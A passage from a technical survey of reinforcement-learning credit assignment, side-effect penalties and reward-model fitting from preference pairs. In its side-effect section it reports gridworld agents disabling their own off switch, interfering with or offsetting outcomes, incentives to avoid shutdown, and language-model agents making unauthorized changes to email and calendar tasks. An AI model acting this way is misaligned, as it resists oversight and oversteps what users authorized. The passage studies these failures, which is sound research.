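With groups of two, GRPO made the model much worse than before training. On 97% of test items, at least 90% of the trained model's samples gave the same answer. A baseline independent of the group reached 0.131, so subtracting the group mean was worse here than ignoring the group. Larger groups prevented the full collapse but left GRPO's error more than twice as high as Team-GRPO's.

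Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, found a similar remedy for matching distributions. Because a single score for the whole group would produce no update under GRPO, their method credits each answer with

2 · (target share − share among the other answers)

Doubling the penalty for repetition accounts for its effect on the other answers. Arabi and colleagues still subtract the group mean, which pushes the model toward fewer distinct answers, but this effect has a weight of only 1/K, or 1/64 for the group size they use. When told to simulate a coin that lands on heads 0.5% of the time, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave heads a probability of 67.8% before training and 4.1% after. On test prompts about opinions and colored balls, training removed 80% to 92% of the error beyond what random sampling would cause.

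GRPO can still work with some rewards that depend on the other answers. Anschel and colleagues used it with groups of 32 and got a model to choose nearly evenly from lists. Every valid item on their lists was equally good, so an even distribution was still the best policy even with half the weight on the frequency penalty. Kulkarni and colleagues wrote their reward, the target share minus the observed share, as the credit each answer should get rather than as an objective for the group. The correct weight on the externality is then 0, and GRPO's weight in their groups of 16 is close to that, at −1/15.

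Team-GRPO would be the wrong choice when rewards are win rates within a group, as in one image-generation method. These win rates always have the same total, so no answer can change the group's mean, and Team-GRPO would produce no useful training signal. GRPO, however, favors answers that win more often.

### When a larger bonus is enough

If the bonus is symmetric, meaning that two answers earn the same amount from the distance between them, a developer can keep GRPO and multiply the bonus by

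2(K − 1) / (K − 2)

This factor is 3 for groups of four and 7/3 for groups of eight. In the four-option test, GRPO with groups of four and a tripled bonus ended at 53.8%, 28.6%, 13.0% and 4.6%, almost the same as Team-GRPO. No multiplier works for groups of two, because the bonus cancels out.

Multiplying quality by distance makes the bonus asymmetric. If two answers with qualities of 0.9 and 0.3 are far apart, the better one earns three times the bonus. The group's objective depends on the sum of the two bonuses, but GRPO gives that sum too little weight and also rewards the gap between them. A larger λ increases both the weight on the sum and the reward for the gap, so no setting gives the correct update. In exact calculations with graded quality and continuous distances, the best setting that Gao and colleagues found reached 11%, 89% and 96% of the best possible objective for groups of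 two, four and eight. With larger groups, tuning the bonus may be good enough in practice.

### Open-ended prompts

Gao and colleagues tested an asymmetric reward of this kind on NoveltyBench, which uses ten answers to each open-ended prompt. It counts the distinct answers, and its utility score adds up the quality of the new ones. The table shows averages over three training runs.

| Model | Group size | Utility | Distinct answers | Quality of first answer |
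|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 4.01 | 4.33 | 7.58 |
| GRPO | 2 | 3.44 | 2.65 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO | 2 | 4.61 | 4.56 | 8.51 |
| GRPO | 8 | 4.12 | 3.51 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO | 8 | 4.68 | 4.55 | 8.70 |

When asked for a random prime number below 50, the model trained with GRPO in groups of two answered 23 in seven of ten samples. The Team-GRPO model gave six different primes. Raising λ from 1 to 2 lowered GRPO's utility from 3.83 to 3.44, which is consistent with the formula for two answers. But GRPO's first answers were better than Team-GRPO's, so a user who reads only one answer might prefer GRPO.

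GRPO also moved the model further from its starting point, which could by itself reduce variety. When the two methods were compared at equal distances from that starting point, Team-GRPO's lead in utility for groups of two fell from 1.16 to 0.84. The reward model and the benchmark's scorer come from the same family, but a different language model acting as judge also preferred Team-GRPO's sets of answers at both group sizes.

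Even a weakened bonus can be useful. Li and colleagues used the group mean with groups of eight. Their Llama 3.1 8B model gave 5.28 distinct answers on NoveltyBench before training, 2.08 after training for quality alone, and 5.49 after training with the bonus. They judged diversity by meaning and used a different quality model, so either choice may explain the contrast with Gao and colleagues' GRPO runs.

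### The cost in noise

Team-GRPO's updates are noisier than those with a leave-one-out baseline. In exact calculations for a symmetric bonus, adjusted for step size, its variance was 5.3 times as high for groups of 3 and 1.1 to 2.1 times as high for groups of 4, 8 and 16. Using more prompts per step reduces this noise but not GRPO's error in the average update, which was 39% to 86% of the size of the correct gradient.

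The extra computation is small if the reward uses pairwise distances, because the developer can reuse those distances after removing an answer. If a judge scores the whole set at once, each group needs K more judgments.

### Credit for the best of several answers

Developers often sample k answers and keep the best one, so some train directly for pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. An answer's credit can then be the group's highest reward minus the highest reward without that answer. A lone correct answer gets +1, but if two are correct, both get zero, as redundant agents in a team would.

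*Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) shows that training for pass@k multiplies a prompt's ordinary update by a factor proportional to the chance that the other k − 1 answers all fail. For k = 4, this chance is 73% on a prompt the model solves 10% of the time and 0.1% on one it solves 90% of the time, so training shifts toward hard prompts. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that the resulting update can conflict with the update that improves single-attempt success.

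In *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, Walder and Karkhanis (2025) trained Gemma 2 9B on math problems for the best of eight answers instead of a single answer. This raised the share of problems solved within 16 attempts from 42.6% to 48.4%, but lowered single-attempt accuracy from 22.2% to 20.7%.

They also warn against subtracting the average credit of the other answers, because those credits depend on the answer being judged. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) avoids this dependence by recomputing each of the other credits without that answer. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, adding this baseline to one of Walder and Karkhanis's methods reduced the variance of the updates by 77.4%. Gao and colleagues show that both papers' unbiased methods are instances of Team-GRPO.

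An unbiased credit can still be too sparse to train well. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (Mahajan, Zhang and Pacchiano, 2026) trains five policies that each contribute one answer. If several answers are correct, the method picks one of the correct answers at random and gives it a credit of 1 minus the share of correct answers. With two correct answers out of five, the chosen answer gets +0.6 instead of zero. This credit is biased for pass@k, but on Sudoku it produced better results than the unbiased version.

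## Penalizing side effects against a baseline state

A task reward usually covers only what the designer wants done. A robot that earns points for crossing a room quickly has no reason to go around a vase in its path, and no designer can list everything the robot should leave alone. A side-effect penalty reduces an agent's reward for changing the world more than the task requires. To measure the change, the designer has to choose a baseline state to compare with the actual one.

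Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's reward at each step as

task reward − β · d(s, s′)

Here s is the present state, s′ is the baseline state, d measures the distance between them, and β is the weight of the penalty. A suitable β makes the penalty large enough to outweigh the little time saved by breaking the vase, but small enough that the agent will still break eggs to make an omelette.

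Unlike a policy-gradient baseline, the choice of s′ changes the objective, because the distance depends on what the agent does.

The penalty also depends on how distance from the baseline state is measured. A simple measure is how easily the agent could get back to the baseline, but this gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible change, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. Relative reachability instead averages, over all states, how much harder each has become to reach. A room with two vases has four states. Breaking one vase puts two of them out of reach, for a distance of 1/2, and breaking both puts three out of reach, for a distance of 3/4. Attainable utility is a similar measure, based on how well the agent could still achieve a range of other goals.

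Krakovna and colleagues tested these choices in gridworlds, which are simulated worlds made of squares. In one, the agent had to push a box out of its way. With the simple measure, the agent pushed the box into a corner, where it could no longer be moved. With the other two measures, the agent took a slightly longer path and left the box movable. The researchers picked the β that gave the best behavior for each penalty, so a badly chosen weight does not explain the failures they found.

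### Comparing with the starting state

The simplest baseline is the starting state. But the world also changes for reasons unrelated to the agent. In the Sushi gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry person, who eats it at the end of the belt. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal, and the route that knocks the dish off the belt is as short as the one that leaves it alone.

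Once the person has eaten the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it, so the agent gets a penalty for what the person did. With relative reachability or attainable utility, the agents learned to take the sushi off the belt, which the paper calls interference. The simple measure did not cause interference, but only because the agent could never restore the starting state, so its penalty was constant and favored neither route.

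### Comparing with a world where the agent never acted

The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent isn't penalized for the meal. With this baseline, the agents left the dish alone.

This baseline fails in another gridworld, where a vase will fall off the end of a belt and break. The agent earns 50 points for taking it off. Suppose an episode lasts 20 steps, the agent rescues the vase on the first step, and it loses 1 point for every step at which the vase's state differs from what it would have been without the agent. If the agent leaves the vase safe, it loses 20 points and ends with 30. If it puts the vase back on the belt, where the vase soon breaks, it might lose only 3 points and end with 47.

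Discounted relative reachability also penalizes making a state slower to reach. Agents trained with it and this baseline took the vase off the belt, collected the reward and put the vase back, which is called offsetting. Versions that penalized only irreversible losses avoided offsetting, because taking the vase off the belt is reversible and so incurred no penalty that putting it back could remove.

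Penalizing only lost options caused a different problem when the agent could disable its own off switch. With the inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch under this penalty, but not under one that also counted gained options. An agent that stays on has more options than one that lets itself be switched off, so penalizing only losses did not discourage disabling the switch. However, counting gains also discourages useful changes.

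Interference and offsetting are both cases of wrong updates rather than misgeneralization, because the penalty made the unwanted behavior score better than the alternatives in the training environment itself.

### Comparing with the previous step

The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had acted as it did until the last step and then done nothing. Under this baseline, taking the vase off the belt incurs a penalty only once, because the rescued vase is already part of the baseline at the next step. In the numerical example, the agent earns 49 points for leaving the vase safe and 48 for putting it back. All the agents trained with this baseline left the vase off the belt.

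A penalty based on only one step can miss delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on a moving belt, the vase is still intact after that step. By the time it breaks, the baseline includes the breakage. The usual remedy is to simulate the future twice, once from the actual state and once from the baseline state, with the agent doing nothing in both. The vase breaks in only one of the simulations, so the agent gets the penalty when it puts the vase on the belt.

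*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline because that baseline penalizes each action only once and never penalizes inaction.

### When undoing an effect is right

Removing every incentive to undo earlier actions can also do harm. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With the stepwise baseline and simulated futures, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. From then on, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no incentive to close the door. If the baseline is instead a world where the agent never acted, the vase should still be standing, so the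 agent can avoid a penalty by closing the door.

They distinguish effects that are only a means to the task, such as the open door, from effects that are its purpose, such as the rescued vase. An agent should undo the first kind but not the second. Neither inaction baseline distinguishes the two. The 2020 paper recommends the baseline of inaction from the start and relies on the task reward to preserve the intended effects, for example by rewarding the agent at every step while the vase is intact instead of once for moving it.

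Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, raise three objections. A reward high enough to prevent offsetting may also be high enough to make the agent ignore other side effects. Many tasks have no distinct finished state, and an agent that keeps earning reward after it finishes has a reason to avoid being shut down.

Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, consider a compromise that compares the agent's plan with inaction over a limited period. The agent would then have a reason to close the door it has just opened, but not to reverse changes from long ago that people may now rely on.

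The 2020 paper also tested a reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable. Without a baseline, this reward encourages an agent to save the sushi for later. Adding a baseline removes the reward for preserving tasks that would have become impossible anyway. The table shows unwanted events per episode. In the last world, the agent collects two coins and can get two boxes permanently stuck.

| Extra reward | Sushi: interference | Vase in the path: side effects | Box: side effects | Coins and boxes: side effects |
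|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, inaction baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These results come from exact calculations, which ran out of memory in a world with three coins and three boxes. With a neural-network approximation, using the baseline reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 per episode. Side effects in the two-coin world rose to 0.53 with or without the baseline.

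### When doing nothing is dangerous

Using either inaction baseline assumes that doing nothing is a sensible standard. For an agent driving on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018 that the stepwise baseline would not penalize this agent for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Lindner and colleagues add that inaction from the start is no safer if the agent takes over from a human driver while the car is moving.

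The two groups disagree about what a baseline should represent. Lindner and colleagues want it to represent a safe policy. The 2020 paper argues that it should represent what happens by default, even if that is bad, because an agent is not responsible for outcomes it did not cause. This reasoning works for the sushi example but is less convincing for the car, because letting go of the wheel is hardly neutral once the agent is driving. A baseline of "keep following the road" would be better, but it requires knowledge of the task, which a general penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

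### Chaotic worlds

In a chaotic world, even a harmless action can eventually change almost everything. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a test built from Conway's Game of Life, a grid where each cell lives or dies depending on its neighbors. Some levels also have spawners, which create live cells at random. Two runs of such a level can end in very different states even if the agent does nothing in both, so the state reached in a single run of inaction is a poor baseline.

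For scoring, they therefore let the world run for 1,000 more steps after an episode, did the same for a copy without the agent, and compared how often each kind of cell appeared in each place. This takes too much simulation to be practical in training, so during training they penalized agents for each cell changed from its starting state and reversed the penalty if the agent restored the cell.

In levels without random elements, a moderate penalty gave a reasonable compromise between task score and safety, though the agents still did considerable damage. With larger penalties, they tended to do nothing. In levels with spawners, the penalty made agents more disruptive to the randomly growing patterns, because destroying new cells brought the board closer to its starting state. An agent would even destroy the spawners. This is the same interference as in the Sushi world, but here it appeared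 in program-generated levels that were not designed to provoke it.

Lindner and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as agents become better at predicting consequences, because more of their ordinary actions will appear to have large effects. They suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes, averaged over disturbances that the agent did not cause. The 2020 paper instead favors comparing outcomes under the same chance events, as twin credit does for search agents. If a person enters the room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time, the agent should not stop the person in those cases, and it should not break the vase itself in the other 90%. An average does not distinguish between these cases. It is unclear how to hold chance events fixed outside a simulation.

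Even a perfect baseline doesn't determine which changes are bad. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant penalized for the mass of waste it releases compared with an idle plant. It would receive a smaller penalty for releasing a little toxic waste than for releasing a larger amount of harmless oxygen.

### Harm relative to a default

Defining harm involves the same choice of baseline. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) defines the harm of an action as the expected loss to a person compared with what would have happened under a default action, without subtracting cases where the person gains. Suppose half of all untreated patients die. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, while treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way, 80% survive. Compared with no treatment, treatment 1 causes no harm and treatment 2 causes a harm of 0.1, because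 it kills a fifth of the half who would have survived anyway. But if treatment 1 is the default, withholding treatment causes a harm of 0.3, because treatment 1 would have saved 60% of the half who die untreated. In a statistical model of a real drug, with a dose of zero as the default, a slightly lower dose reduced harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) proposes a rival definition, but it also depends on a default, and the paper grants that reasonable people can disagree about that default. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the idea to sequences of decisions. It subtracts a weighted harm rate from the reward, measuring harm relative to an action that the designer fixes in advance or takes from a baseline policy. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) applies a similar standard to a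 whole deployment, which it counts as detrimental if the result is worse than it would have been with no agent.

### Tests with language models

Most experiments on side-effect penalties date from 2018 to 2020 and used small simulated worlds. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapted attainable utility to language models. Its method chooses among a model's possible actions without training the model. Several weaker models score each action, and the penalty is the total difference between those scores and the ones they give a baseline action. The penalty's weight rises after a violation and falls otherwise, which steers the violation rate toward a chosen target.

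One test used a text adventure in which players can lie, steal or hurt others. The game has no "do nothing" option, so the baseline was the available action with the fewest ethical violations.

| Method | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0.0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

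With a target of 15%, violations fell substantially with no apparent loss of reward. But the method's guarantee assumes that the baseline is safe, which was true by definition in this test. Only violations beyond those of the least bad option counted, so the baseline scored zero even when every option was harmful. In a second test, on code changes, the rate of unwanted outcomes stayed within 1.1 percentage points of the target with each of four baselines. The method adjusts the weight until it meets the target, so this result is only limited evidence that the choice of baseline doesn't matter. A poor baseline could still make the agent less useful.

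Other recent work measures side effects without penalizing them, and it has largely stopped using inaction as the standard. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks and compared each change they made with a list of changes the user had authorized. The models made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of all runs, from 5.5% for the best model to 25.9% for the worst, and in 12.8% of runs that achieved the user's goal. Many of these unauthorized changes followed ambiguous requests where the model should have asked first, such as a request to forward an email when two matched the description. On unambiguous tasks, the models made unauthorized changes in 4.1% of successful runs.

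A list of authorized changes avoids offsetting, because the task's intended effects never count against the agent. But somebody has to write the list for every task, and a general penalty was meant to save that work. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses a looser standard for coding agents, based on whether a careful, competent agent could have finished the task without the effect. Making a script executable may be part of a request, for example, but letting every user on the machine modify it generally is not.

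*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) found that its agents rarely made unrequested changes. But it audited the requests that agents sent, not the final state of the system, and each task involved a single platform, where an unintended change affects only one record.

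## What a reward model learns from pairs of answers

When rewards come from a reward model, the pairs of answers in its training data can affect what the policy learns, whatever baseline the developer subtracts later.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers answer y to answer y′ for the same prompt x is

P(y beats y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

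Here r is the score. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 point means winning 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 points means 88%. To fit the scores, the developer minimizes the average of

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

over the labeled pairs. The loss is 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by 2 points and 2.13 if it trails by 2.

The loss depends only on differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt, so adding an offset c(x) to the score of every answer to prompt x does not change the loss. The offset hardly matters for policy training, where it acts like a baseline that depends only on the prompt.

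### Selecting answers across prompts

The offset matters when a developer compares scores between prompts, for example to filter a training set. Suppose two answers to one prompt score 2 and 1, and two answers to another score 0.5 and 0. A developer who keeps the two highest-scoring answers keeps both from the first prompt. Adding 3 to both scores for the second prompt wouldn't change the loss, but the developer would then keep both answers to that prompt instead.

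In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested how useful scores are for this kind of selection. They pooled answers to many prompts, kept the 30% that a reward model scored highest, and looked up how helpful human raters had found them on a scale from 0 to 4. With six existing reward models, the selected answers averaged 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection.

The researchers then subtracted the mean score of 12 other answers to the same prompt from each answer's score. This left every ranking within a prompt unchanged but lowered the average rating of the selected answers by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The offsets therefore carried useful information, even in the three models trained on pairwise preferences. Since the loss does not determine the offsets, this information probably comes from how the networks generalize. Features that predict a good answer to one prompt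 also raise the scores of answers to others.

About a quarter of the variation in these ratings was between prompts, so favoring prompts with good answers helped. A developer who wants equal coverage of all prompts can keep the best answer to each one, and the offsets then have no effect.

A second experiment used small Qwen3 models trained on human ratings of four answers per prompt. One version learned both the differences between the ratings and each prompt's mean rating, while another learned only the differences. With 1.7 billion parameters, the first version selected answers rated 0.12 points higher than the second's, but ranked answers to the same prompt slightly less accurately (75.3% against 76.1%). Giving each prompt the mean rating of a different prompt removed the benefit. A reward model's accuracy on pairs therefore doesn't reliably predict how well it selects data across prompts.

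On another dataset, learning the correct means outperformed Bradley–Terry training by 0.18 points. That gap has more than one possible cause, because Bradley–Terry training uses only which answer won, not how far apart the ratings were.

### Where the winners and losers come from

Developers can also create pairs without raters, by taking the winner from a good source and the loser from a bad one. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what a reward model learns if the winner and loser for each prompt are drawn independently.

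Let p₊(y) be the probability of answer y among the winners and p₋(y) its probability among the losers. A pair in which y beats y′ appears with probability p₊(y) · p₋(y′), and the reverse appears with probability p₊(y′) · p₋(y). When the two answers meet, y therefore wins with probability

p₊(y) · p₋(y′) / [p₊(y) · p₋(y′) + p₊(y′) · p₋(y)]

Dividing the top and bottom by the top gives exactly the Bradley–Terry formula, with the score

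r(y) = log [p₊(y) / p₋(y)]

An answer's score thus depends on how much more common it is among winners than among losers. The table compares two possible sources of losers for the same set of winners. One is a weak model that makes many mistakes and writes plainly. The other model also makes more mistakes than the source of the winners, but polishes its answers about as often.

| Type of answer | Share of winners | Share of losers, weak model | Score | Share of losers, similar style | Score |
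|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, polished | 60% | 10% | +1.79 | 40% | +0.41 |
| Correct, plain | 30% | 30% | 0 | 20% | +0.41 |
| Wrong, polished | 9% | 3% | +1.10 | 30% | −1.20 |
| Wrong, plain | 1% | 57% | −4.04 | 10% | −2.30 |

When the rejected answers come from the weak model, the reward model scores a polished wrong answer above a plain correct one, because polish distinguishes the two sources so well. This error is in the training signal, not in how the reward model generalizes. The model fits its data perfectly, and in that data a polished wrong answer is preferred in 75% of its comparisons with a plain correct one. When the rejected answers are similar in style to the preferred ones, polished and plain correct answers get the same score, and wrong answers of either style score lower.

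Losing answers can also be too good. In a simulation with 16 possible answers, Pukdee and colleagues varied the losers from very bad to nearly the best, and adjusted the winners so that the correct scores stayed the same. At both extremes, the pairs only weakly constrained some differences between scores, and the learned ranking was less accurate. For example, if nearly all losers are the same few bad answers, the data contain little information about how the good answers compare.

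The formula does not apply if a developer creates the winning answer by editing the losing one, because the two are then not independent. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley–Terry model may not fit such data.

### Which pairs count most

The comparison distribution is how often each pair of answers appears in the data, regardless of which one wins. Pukdee and colleagues show that, apart from constants, the Bradley–Terry loss is

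Σ (pair's share of the data) · (mismatch on that pair)

The mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real preference probability and the one predicted from the scores, which is zero only if the two are equal. If some set of scores matches every pair, those scores are the best fit no matter how often each pair appears. Otherwise, the fit is closer on the pairs that appear more often.

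Mixed opinions can easily produce preference rates that no set of scores can match. Suppose 55% of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 45% rank them B, C, A. The table shows the best fit when each pair appears equally often.

| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first answer | Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | 37% |
| A against C | 55% | 73% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

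The fitted scores are 0 for A, 0.53 for B and −0.99 for C. B gets the highest score even though a majority of raters prefers A to each of the other answers. If raters compared A with B more than 4.5 times as often as they compared each of the other pairs, A would score highest with the same rater preferences.

More data does not remove this kind of error. In another simulation by Pukdee and colleagues, 131,072 comparisons reduced the average error in the predicted preferences to 2.8 percentage points when the Bradley–Terry model was correct, but only to 6.6 points when it was not.

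The reward model's form can make the problem worse. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a result for reward models that score answers by a weighted sum of fixed features. Such a model can rank an answer below one that every rater considers worse, because the same weights also have to fit all the other pairs.

The choice of pairs also affects how well a reward model works on new data. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them on pairs from one of these, UltraFeedback. Training on UltraFeedback gave 82.2% accuracy, SHP gave 78.4%, and two datasets that focus on safety gave 74.0% and 74.8%. They attribute part of the difference to how well each dataset constrains the score differences that matter in the test. But by their measure, the dataset that gave 74.8% constrained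 these differences least, even though it didn't give the lowest accuracy, so the measure explains the results only roughly.

### Raters who disagree

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that if every pair appears equally often, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their average win rates. This is equivalent to ranking them by Borda count, a voting rule. In the A, B, C example, B wins 45% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, so its average is 72.5%. That places it above A, which averages 55%, and C, which averages 22.5%.

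This is because a small increase in an answer's score changes the loss in proportion to the gap between its predicted and real average win rates. At the best fit, this gap is zero for every answer. For example, A's predicted win rates of 37% and 73% average 55%, which is its real average. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the scores and the real averages give the same ranking. According to Halpern and colleagues, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo found this property in 1929 while working on how to score tournaments.

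If the developer instead draws both answers in a pair independently from a pool, an answer's learned rank depends on its win rate against a random member of the pool. The ranking of A and B therefore depends on how common C is, and B outranks A only if C makes up more than 10% of the pool.

Average win rates also don't reflect how strongly each rater prefers an answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. Suppose this information is worth 10 points to each of the 20% of users who need it and minus one point to each of the other 80%. Including it adds 1.2 points of value on average, but answers that include it win only 20% of comparisons, so the reward model gives them a lower score. Siththaranjan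 and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone. Ranking by win rate gives the same order as ranking by average value when the variation between raters is similar for every answer and reasonably well behaved.

Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 55% who prefer A falsely report the ranking A, C, B, then B's average win rate falls to 0.45 and C's rises to 0.50. A's remains 0.55, so A now gets the highest score.

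The same averaging happens when a developer combines labels based on different criteria. In the HH-RLHF dataset, raters judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, but the reward model's input does not include which criterion they used. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get harmful answers from a chatbot.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
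|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness labels | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on harmlessness labels | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Trained on both, cautious scoring | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last model predicts a range of possible scores for each answer and ranks answers by the low end of that range. This lowers the rank of answers that do well by one criterion and badly by the other. When the researchers used the same model without ranking by the low end, it ranked the harmful answer higher 32.1% of the time, so predicting a range did not help by itself.

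### Near-duplicate answers

Language models often write the same answer in slightly different words, and these variants can change the ranking of other answers. The effect is easiest to see when raters choose among more than two options. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, give the example of people who split evenly between "dog" and "cat". Adding "feline" as a third option should divide the cat lovers' votes and leave the dog lovers' votes unchanged. The standard extension of the Bradley–Terry model to several options assumes that the ratio of "dog" votes to "cat" votes stays the same, so it would predict a third of the votes for each word.

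They showed that this assumption can reverse what a reward model learns. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, and about 70% of simulated raters preferred GPT-4's more informative answers. A reward model trained on pairs with one answer from each model predicted the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases. When the training sets instead had one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, accuracy fell below 50%, because the three GPT-4 answers split 70% of the votes, or about 23% each, while the single GPT-3.5 answer got 30% and therefore the highest score.

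Comparing answers in pairs avoids this vote splitting, but near-duplicates can still change average win rates. Suppose B in the earlier example is replaced by nine versions that all raters consider equally good. Each version wins 45% of its comparisons with A, half of those with the other versions, and all of those with C, for an average of 0.545. A still averages 0.55, so it now ranks first. The extra versions of B reduced C's share of the pool, so wins over C now add less to B's average.

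In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that the standard way of fitting a reward model is sensitive to near-duplicate answers, and they propose a weighted version. They represent answers as points in a space where similar answers are close together. An answer's weight is the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights.

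For example, three answers at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If the developer adds a similar answer at (0.9, 1), its weight is 0.395 and the weight of the answer at (1, 1) falls to 0.025. Together they have 0.42, while the weights of the other two answers fall slightly to 0.34 and 0.24. The closer the new answer is to an existing one, the less the weights of the others change. Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding a very similar answer also changes the learned scores very little, provided that raters value similar answers similarly.

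In a test meant to illustrate the problem, GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of Paris and played three types of raters who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard fit, adding near-duplicates changed the topic with the highest average score from romance to art. With the weighted fit, the averages hardly changed. The data were chosen to demonstrate the effect, so the test does not show how common it is in practice.

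The weighted fit makes the ranking stable but does not establish which ranking is right. If A represents a third of the space, C a third, and the nine versions of B together a third, B ranks first, as it did with three answers. If C represents less than a tenth of the space, A ranks first. The result therefore depends on how the developer measures similarity and on which possible answers the space includes.

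### How much the choice of pairs can cost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how badly users can fare. They assume that each user values each answer at between 0 and 1 and picks the better of two answers with probability σ(β · difference in value), so a larger β means more consistent choices. They divide the average value of the best possible policy by that of the learned policy, and call the worst-case ratio the distortion.

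If each user provides one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about β/2 for large β, even with unlimited users. Training a policy on a reward model has a distortion of at least about β and at most on the order of β² if the policy can change freely. But developers usually keep the policy close to a reference model. The distortion can then grow exponentially with β, or even be unbounded if the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently.

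The exponential case involves three answers, a, b and c. Suppose β is 10 and 99.98% of users value c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0, while the other 0.02% value b at 1 and the others at 0. The average value is then about 0.1 for a and 0.0002 for b, and a wins 73% of direct comparisons with b. But b beats c slightly more often than a does (0.0245% of the time against 0.0223%), because the minority almost always prefers b to c. If nearly all comparisons involve c, the reward model therefore scores b higher than a. A policy that has to stay close to a reference model that almost never writes c can then end up choosing b, even though its average value is 500 times lower than a's.

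This example is extreme. For b to score higher, a and b would have to be compared with c about 21,000 times as often as with each other. The proof relies on comparison data that differ greatly from the reference model's outputs, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the outcome can be when the two match.

They also point out that the same issue affects Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models that fits a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes. Chatbot Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often than others, which can affect the ranking.

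### Broad acceptance or majority support

Ranking B above A in the three-answer example is not obviously a mistake. Every rater ranks B first or second, while 45% rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe this preference for widely acceptable answers over divisive ones as the usual defense of the Borda count. The usual criticism is that the method rewards bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

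A developer can switch to majority support without intending to. Many developers collect several labels for each pair and clean the data by keeping only the majority's choice. This changes how the reward model resolves disagreement, because A then wins both of its comparisons outright and gets the highest score.

A more deliberate alternative is a maximal lottery, a probability distribution over answers that no other distribution beats on average in pairwise comparisons. If a majority prefers one answer, such as A, to each of the others, the lottery always picks that answer. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the lottery mixes all three. Nash learning from human feedback trains a policy directly on pairwise preferences between its answers and an opponent's. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) shows that the target of this training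 is a maximal lottery.

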